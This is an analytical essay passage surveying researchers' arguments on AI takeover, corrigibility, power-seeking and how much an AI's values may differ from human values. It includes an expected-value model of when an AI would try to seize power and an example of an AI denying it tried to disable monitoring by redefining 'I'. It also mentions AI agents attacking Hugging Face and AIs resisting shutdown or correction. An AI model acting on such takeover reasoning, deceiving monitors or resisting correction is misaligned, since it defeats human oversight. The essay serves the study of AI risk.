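These theorems apply whether the ruler is a person or a machine. Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, compared the two in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), which he presented as rough notes. He thinks roughly human-level AI systems might live up to our moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Today's models are generally more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Developers can also choose what to reward, while evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness or cruelty.

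But neither ruler would be randomly chosen. If an AI seized power, its training must have failed in at least one important way. Davidson thinks this is mainly evidence that the AI never learned to be honest or to accept correction, but it also raises the chance that the AI's other values are wrong, perhaps completely alien. A person who seized power would also be more likely than most people to be ruthless. If one person in 100 is ruthless, and ruthless people are 50 times as likely as others to try to take over the world, then about a third of the people who try are ruthless. Davidson expects would-be dictators to be unusually narcissistic or psychopathic, and points out that people can be vengeful and sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI.

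Values that differ more from ours may not always be worse, because a mind can be similar to ours and still be cruel. A sadist understands pain and cares about what other people feel, so in many ways he is more like most people than an AI that only wants to make paperclips is. But he wants some people to suffer more. The brain circuit that Byrnes proposes to explain human kindness would also make an enemy's distress feel good. A universe of paperclips would contain neither happiness nor torture, so an AI that copied nearly all of human psychology, including spite, could be worse than one that copied none of it.

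The record of human dictators is of limited use here because every dictator so far has depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and all of them have grown old or lost power. A person with an obedient AI army might need nobody's cooperation and could perhaps live indefinitely. He might become kinder once he had nothing to fear, or he might give orders that even his own generals would have refused.

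People would probably prefer a decent human ruler to a typical misaligned AI, and a well-trained AI to a typical tyrant. So it would be a mistake to always prefer the human just because human values are more familiar. We do seem to be more uncertain about AI rulers, because we know roughly what the best and worst humans want.

### Whether slight kindness would be enough

Nate Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed about whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an AI that didn't share our goals could use the matter and energy we depend on. Christiano replied in the comments that sparing humanity would use very little of such an AI's resources, so even a tiny amount of kindness might be enough. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people would die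 because of one at 11 percent, which suggests he thought most people would survive in about half of such takeovers.

An AI would give up very little by leaving us the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is less than half a billionth of the sun's light. If it could use all the sunlight for its own purposes and valued that at 1, it would leave us our share as long as it valued our survival at more than about 0.45 billionths.

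However, if a slightly kind AI values each additional human life the same small amount, and the same resources always produce something it likes more, it will spend nothing on people. Slight kindness saves us only if the AI puts a special value on the first small share of resources that keeps us alive. People can value other species this way, as when someone who wouldn't give up much for pandas still doesn't want them to go extinct.

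Soares doubted that an AI would have the right kind of kindness by default. In the discussion of his essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he questioned whether even people have it. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend it on helping the fish become creatures that understand friendship. The fish might not want this. Similarly, an AI that cared about us slightly might replace us with something it considered an improvement.

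Christiano thought that many people respect the wishes of weaker creatures that already exist, and that an AI might too, especially after learning from human writing. He seems right that the wish to leave others alone is common. But people have also destroyed many habitats they would have preferred to keep, usually because saving them was inconvenient.

In 2024, Yudkowsky compared asking an AI to spare the sunlight that reaches Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was then about $170 billion, for $77. That sunlight is about the same fraction of the sun's output as $77 was of Arnault's fortune. Arnault wouldn't hand over the money just because he could easily afford it, so wealth alone doesn't produce generosity. But few billionaires would let someone die in front of them to save $77, so the comparison doesn't show that a slightly kind AI would refuse to spare the sunlight.

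Sparing people might also require an AI to give up more than sunlight. An AI that had only just taken power might worry that humans would build a rival AI or try to shut it down. It could kill most people before it was secure enough to be generous, or as a side effect of rushing to build factories. A slightly kind AI would be more likely to spare us if it could easily keep us from threatening it.

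Even if it worked, people might live on one planet for as long as their ruler allowed, with no say over anything else. Someone who cares mostly about whether their children survive could tolerate that, but someone who hoped humanity would settle the galaxy would consider it almost as great a loss as extinction. So how much difference is too much depends partly on what people hoped the future would contain.

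## How much difference is too much if power stays limited

A utilitarian and a Christian who each think the other would ruin the universe if given full control of it can still live on the same street for decades. Neither can force the other to live by their values, and both would lose a lot by trying. If AI systems face similar limits, people might be able to tolerate AI values that would be disastrous if the AI were in charge.

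### Getting along without shared values

Grace describes a region of values, wider than the human range, within which incentives can reliably keep an agent from doing harm. Society depends on this region, since even unusually evil people do little harm most of the time because it isn't in their interest. She concedes that the region is probably smaller for more capable agents, though she thinks it would still exist. For example, a burglar who can open any lock and erase any recording has little to fear from the police, so only his own scruples would stop him from robbing you.

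She also argues that power depends less on individual intelligence than people assume, so the region might not shrink quickly. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than any person would probably do better by selling its work than by competing with everyone else, and if its owners kept the money, it might gain little power. But thousands of AI agents working together are more like the Manhattan Project than like a lone genius, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face organized themselves without anyone asking them to.

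The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people use "human values" to mean several different things. Individual aims are mostly selfish and differ from person to person, and cultures have always differed in their tastes. But people do share rules for getting along, such as not murdering or stealing, and would suffer terribly without them. Barnett thinks that even aliens might arrive at rules like these, so an AI's values wouldn't have to fall within an extremely narrow range.

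One critic replied that such rules protect only those who count as persons, and that "do not murder" has never applied to animals. Barnett expects AI to learn from our writing and work within our legal system, where humans already count as persons. He argued that a fairly wide range of AI values would be acceptable, but he did not claim that AI's values will necessarily fall within that range.

Guive Assadi, of the AI company Mechanize, thinks AI could have a selfish reason to include us. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, he proposes letting future AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own property. They would then want all property to be secure, including ours, even if humans no longer did any useful work. He points out that the other 49 states could change the law and take everything in Alaska, worth about a trillion dollars. They don't, largely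 because everyone else would wonder who was next and would have less reason to work. He says Russia's industrial output fell by 80 percent when the Bolsheviks seized nearly all of the country's land and factories.

Filan objects that Alaskans are useful and much like other Americans, while AIs could draw a line between themselves and people who produce nothing. Assadi answers that weaker AIs would also expect to become obsolete, so they would oppose a rule that took property from the useless. This answer holds only if AIs expect newer models to replace them and can't find a line that excludes humans but safely includes themselves. Settlers in North America and Australia found such a line when they took most of the land from the people already living there but kept strict property rights among themselves.

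Yudkowsky thinks trade would protect us even less. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But he writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that this law doesn't stop horses from being sent to the glue factory once cars replace them. The law explains why trading is better than not trading, but a much stronger party may be able to take what it wants instead.

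A balance of power among several AIs wouldn't necessarily help either. In an appendix to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a very strong explanation of why it would make fragile values less dangerous, though he thinks there might be one. Several AIs with strange values could divide up the universe and each fill its share with something worthless to us, so people would benefit from the balance only if they kept a share of their own.

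### The argument from alien motives

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to escape all such limits. Joe Carlsmith reconstructs their central argument like this:

1. Anything like current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What these AIs want most is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
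3. Superintelligent AIs like this could take over the world and get what they want most.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create such a world.

Carlsmith sees this as the old argument from value fragility with "alien" in place of "not exactly right." Yudkowsky emphasizes a difference between the two. In a remark Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music or freedom. He expects an AI's goals to be roughly right in training but to lead to very different results once the AI has other options.

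Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if it optimized hard enough. But this only rules out building what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, an AI that people would trust to run the universe without accepting correction. Carlsmith wants developers to build something closer to a corrigible AI, which follows instructions and doesn't resist shutdown or seize power. It could still refuse an immoral order, as a conscientious objector would, as long as it didn't fight attempts to retrain it.

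He points out that the usual arguments imply that even an AI with perfect values would take over, because it could do more good by ruling than by leaving decisions to fallible people. Making an AI's values more human therefore wouldn't be enough to keep people in control.

Carlsmith's main objection is that "alien" implies much less than the argument needs. An AI with strange motives will behave oddly in some situations. It causes a disaster only if such a situation actually arises and gives it a chance to seize power, and its odd behavior is to seize it. Suppose an AI had a bizarre idea of politeness that made it refuse to speak to anyone named Keith. Its motives would differ from ours, but Keith could get help elsewhere. Similarly, adversarial images can fool image classifiers, but the classifiers still label most new photographs of cats correctly. He adds that an AI that might destroy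 the world has to be far more reliable than these classifiers.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strange motives would lead to a takeover because an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it could always use a little more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but one that may be weaker than its reasons not to. A slight wish for more resources would be enough only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI.

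### Forbidding an action and pursuing a goal

The safety of a corrigible AI depends largely on rules about individual actions. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who refuses to lie now even though telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies later. If her goal were to minimize her own lies, she would lie now. Similarly, a corrigible AI should ask whether the action it is considering follows its instructions. An AI that tried to maximize the number of instructions it obeyed over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown.

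An agent uses a rule like this as a filter, discarding actions that break it and choosing among the rest for other reasons. Carlsmith thinks a concept doesn't have to be as good for filtering as it does for maximizing. For example, two people can agree almost completely on which photographs show cats and still pick very different images as the most catlike one possible.

He then compares an AI that values honesty with one that values "schmonesty," which produces honest behavior throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. Suppose the first AI is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power. The second is also safe if schmonesty forbids the same lies when lying would bring it power. People rely on this kind of overlap too. Bob and Sally may disagree about what counts as honest in far-fetched cases, but you can trust Sally in an unusual situation without assuming that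 Bob would lie in it.

How dangerous schmonesty is depends partly on where it differs from honesty. Suppose it forbids writing fiction, because novels contain false sentences. The AI would be useless to novelists but no more dangerous than an honest one. Now suppose that "I" in schmonesty means only the copy of the AI that is currently speaking. Its operators ask whether it has tried to disable their monitoring, and it says no, because it was another copy that tried. This version might differ from honesty in far fewer cases, but some of them are cases where people most need a true answer. This version also relies on a reflective concept, since what counts as "I" depends on the mind using the word.

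Carlsmith says nobody has made a case for the fragility of corrigibility comparable to the one for the fragility of value. Such a case would have to show that slightly different rules that led to identical behavior in training and testing would probably lead to a catastrophic attempt to seize power.

### How rules can fail

An AI with a long-term goal has a reason to look for gaps in its rules. If you tell it to make as much money as possible over ten years without lying, it might find a plan that does nearly the same harm as a lie but contains no false statement. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem. Adding prohibitions is of limited help if there are thousands of ways to take over. Carlsmith notes that the problem would arise even for an AI with fully human ideals of virtue.

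A rule also needs the right weight. If it's too weak, a big enough prize will outweigh it. If it's absolute, the AI may become too cautious to be useful, since almost any business decision carries some small risk of breaking a law. Carlsmith's best guess is that developers should avoid absolute rules, which means accepting that some prize could, in principle, be large enough to outweigh the rule.

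One reader of *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replied that researchers originally meant corrigibility to avoid this conflict between rules and goals. Like Byrnes, this reader thinks people follow norms because they desire approval, and that ordinary training won't give an AI that desire. The reader expects developers to train AI mostly to achieve results, which would leave it with superficial rules that conflict with its underlying goals. The reader would rather give an AI the single goal of empowering the people it works for.

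Max Harms wants to go at least as far, arguing in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its operators, has no views about how the world should be and doesn't mind being switched off. He expects any grander preferences, even ones we agree with, to become distorted as the AI improves itself. Such a design would rule out Carlsmith's conscientious objector. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Scott Alexander defends corrigibility and addresses an obvious objection, that an AI is easy to turn evil if it never resists the attempt.

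The more plans an AI considers, the more likely it is to find a gap between schmonesty and honesty. Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest plan in every 10,000 plans considered. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. An AI with the same concept that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one, and it will choose that plan if the dishonesty makes the plan work better.

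Carlsmith said in his talk that intense search is a reason to be scared, but might be less of a problem for rules than for goals. That seems right when the AI only checks whether an action is permitted. The advantage of rules shrinks when the AI also searches for the most effective plan its rules allow.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would constantly face unfamiliar situations. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, from their book's website, they point out that almost all modern food is extreme compared with what our ancestors could eat. They argue that, with enough new options, practically every choice an AI makes would be extreme in the same way. Carlsmith replies that new technology may reveal that an AI's favorite world differs from ours, but that this doesn't show the AI would stop accepting correction.

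Developers can test an AI for gaps, but the results may no longer apply if its abilities suddenly improve. Carlsmith's advice to keep increases in ability separate from dangerous new options would help, but someone at his talk described a scenario that would leave no time for this. In that scenario, an AI company's systems have just invented a more brainlike design that works quite differently from the old one, which China has stolen. Because of the theft, the company has two months to put a million copies of the new design in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that a new kind of AI would be a great reason to worry that existing safety methods would stop working.

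He doesn't expect such a change by default. The review *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* similarly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares still sound as though they assume a sudden jump. *Max Harms's Shortform* sketches a plan to build superintelligence slowly and make sure people can strike deals with it, even if it wants strange things. The plan depends on AI not jumping to godlike abilities, because an AI that could take what it wanted would have little reason to bargain.

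Strange motives make all these problems harder, because people can't easily predict how an AI will apply an alien concept to a new case. People also learn little from testing an AI that is only pretending to behave well. Carlsmith thinks developers could still get a lot of useful work from AI of intermediate ability, including help making later systems safe. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to refuse power.

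### Wanting power and seizing it

Many arguments for AI risk go from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal to the conclusion that AI will seize it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that two further claims need support: that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it might still care enough about people not to sacrifice them for tea.

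He thinks language models already show some of these scruples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it wouldn't infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. This is weak evidence, because models that refuse harmful requests in a chat have attempted similar tasks when they controlled robot arms.

Thorstad also wrote in June 2026 that no existing example of an AI learning the wrong goal was nearly as severe as the argument requires. The attack on Hugging Face a month later was far less serious than conquering the world, but quite close to robbing a bank.

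He is more convincing about mathematical arguments for power-seeking. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain kind of decision problem, most ways of assigning rewards favor keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room that offers three other outcomes. If you assign each outcome a different value at random, the best one will be in the room three times out of four.

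Thorstad replies that agents don't get their values by shuffling. He could help an old lady cross the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her, and adding more crimes to the list doesn't make him much more likely to commit one. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland," a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. Turner's way of counting implies that most agents would then choose Dreamland. If that seems absurd, counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

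This leaves open what values training will produce. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence wouldn't need anywhere near perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But it might reach that conclusion and disempower humanity anyway, just as psychopaths can often tell that something is wrong and still do it.

### How the danger point moves

These arguments give different answers to Kokotajlo's question, mainly because they make different assumptions about power.

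| | Difference becomes too great when | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI has any open-ended desire that people don't share | Taking over costs a superintelligence almost nothing |
| Carlsmith | An AI's motives fail to rule out seizing power in a situation it actually meets | Developers can limit its options and test it first |
| Thorstad | An AI cares so little about people that it would disempower them for its own gain | Capable AI can learn ordinary scruples |
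| Grace | Incentives can no longer keep an AI in line | AI's advantage over society stays limited |
| Barnett | An AI rejects basic rules such as those against murder, or excludes people from them | AI grows up within existing law and culture |

Carlsmith divides an AI's motives for or against going rogue into how satisfied it is with the peaceful alternative, how averse it is to the means, how much it wants to avoid failing and how much it wants power. A simple model shows how these motives interact. Suppose an AI gets c units a year of whatever it wants by cooperating and would get T units a year after taking over. A takeover takes d years, succeeds with probability p, and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. The AI cares about the next H years, and its rule against seizing power counts as a cost of R units. It will try to take over when:

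p × T × (H − d) > c × H + R

If c = 1, T = 10, d = 5 and H = 10, cooperation is worth 10 units and a successful takeover is worth 50.

| Chance of success | Expected value of trying | Minimum strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | No rule needed |
| 30% | 15 | 5 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 90% | 45 | 35 |

If the AI's chance of successfully seizing power is below 20 percent, it cooperates even if it has no objection to seizing power. This is Grace's wider region, where strange values are tolerable because the AI would gain less by acting on them than by cooperating. As the AI's power grows, it needs a stronger rule against seizing power to keep it cooperative, so a difference in values that was harmless at a 10 percent chance of success could be disastrous at 90 percent.

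A longer time horizon also makes the AI more willing to gamble, but mostly when the horizon is short. Without a rule, an AI that cares about only the next five years would never attempt a takeover, because the attempt would take all five. With a horizon of six years, it would need at least a 60 percent chance of success, and with ten years, 20 percent. Even with an endless horizon, it would need 10 percent. Grace gives the example of someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game and so has no reason to spend the time gathering resources. She thinks companies may have little reason to give AI goals that extend a century ahead, since people rarely plan that far. Carlsmith adds that AI with short horizons could still do valuable work, such as watching other systems for suspicious behavior.

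An AI might accept far lower odds of success if it had more to gain. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes an AI that wants cat videos and is vastly better at making them than you are. Even if you could make it a hundred a day, it would try to take your resources with only a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding. An AI that wanted to use the whole universe might accept even worse odds, unless it had strong rules or a goal it could fully satisfy.

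The chance of correction matters partly because a takeover is less likely to succeed if people can notice and stop it. People can also catch smaller errors. Suppose an AI misapplies its rules in one of every 10,000 dangerous decisions. Over 1,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one error is about 10 percent, and over a million it is practically certain. If people catch and reverse 999 of every 1,000 errors, the chance that at least one gets through in a million decisions falls to about 10 percent. This assumes that the errors are independent, but copies of the same model might all make the same error at once. It also assumes that people can reverse the errors they catch, but they won't be able to reverse a successful takeover.

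AIs could also gradually become harder to correct. Someone at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that a corrigible AI is open to changes in its values, including changes that make it less corrigible, while an AI that has stopped being corrigible will tend to stay that way. Given enough time, every AI might end up resisting correction. Carlsmith replied that people would have to keep counteracting this drift, with help from AI that was still corrigible.
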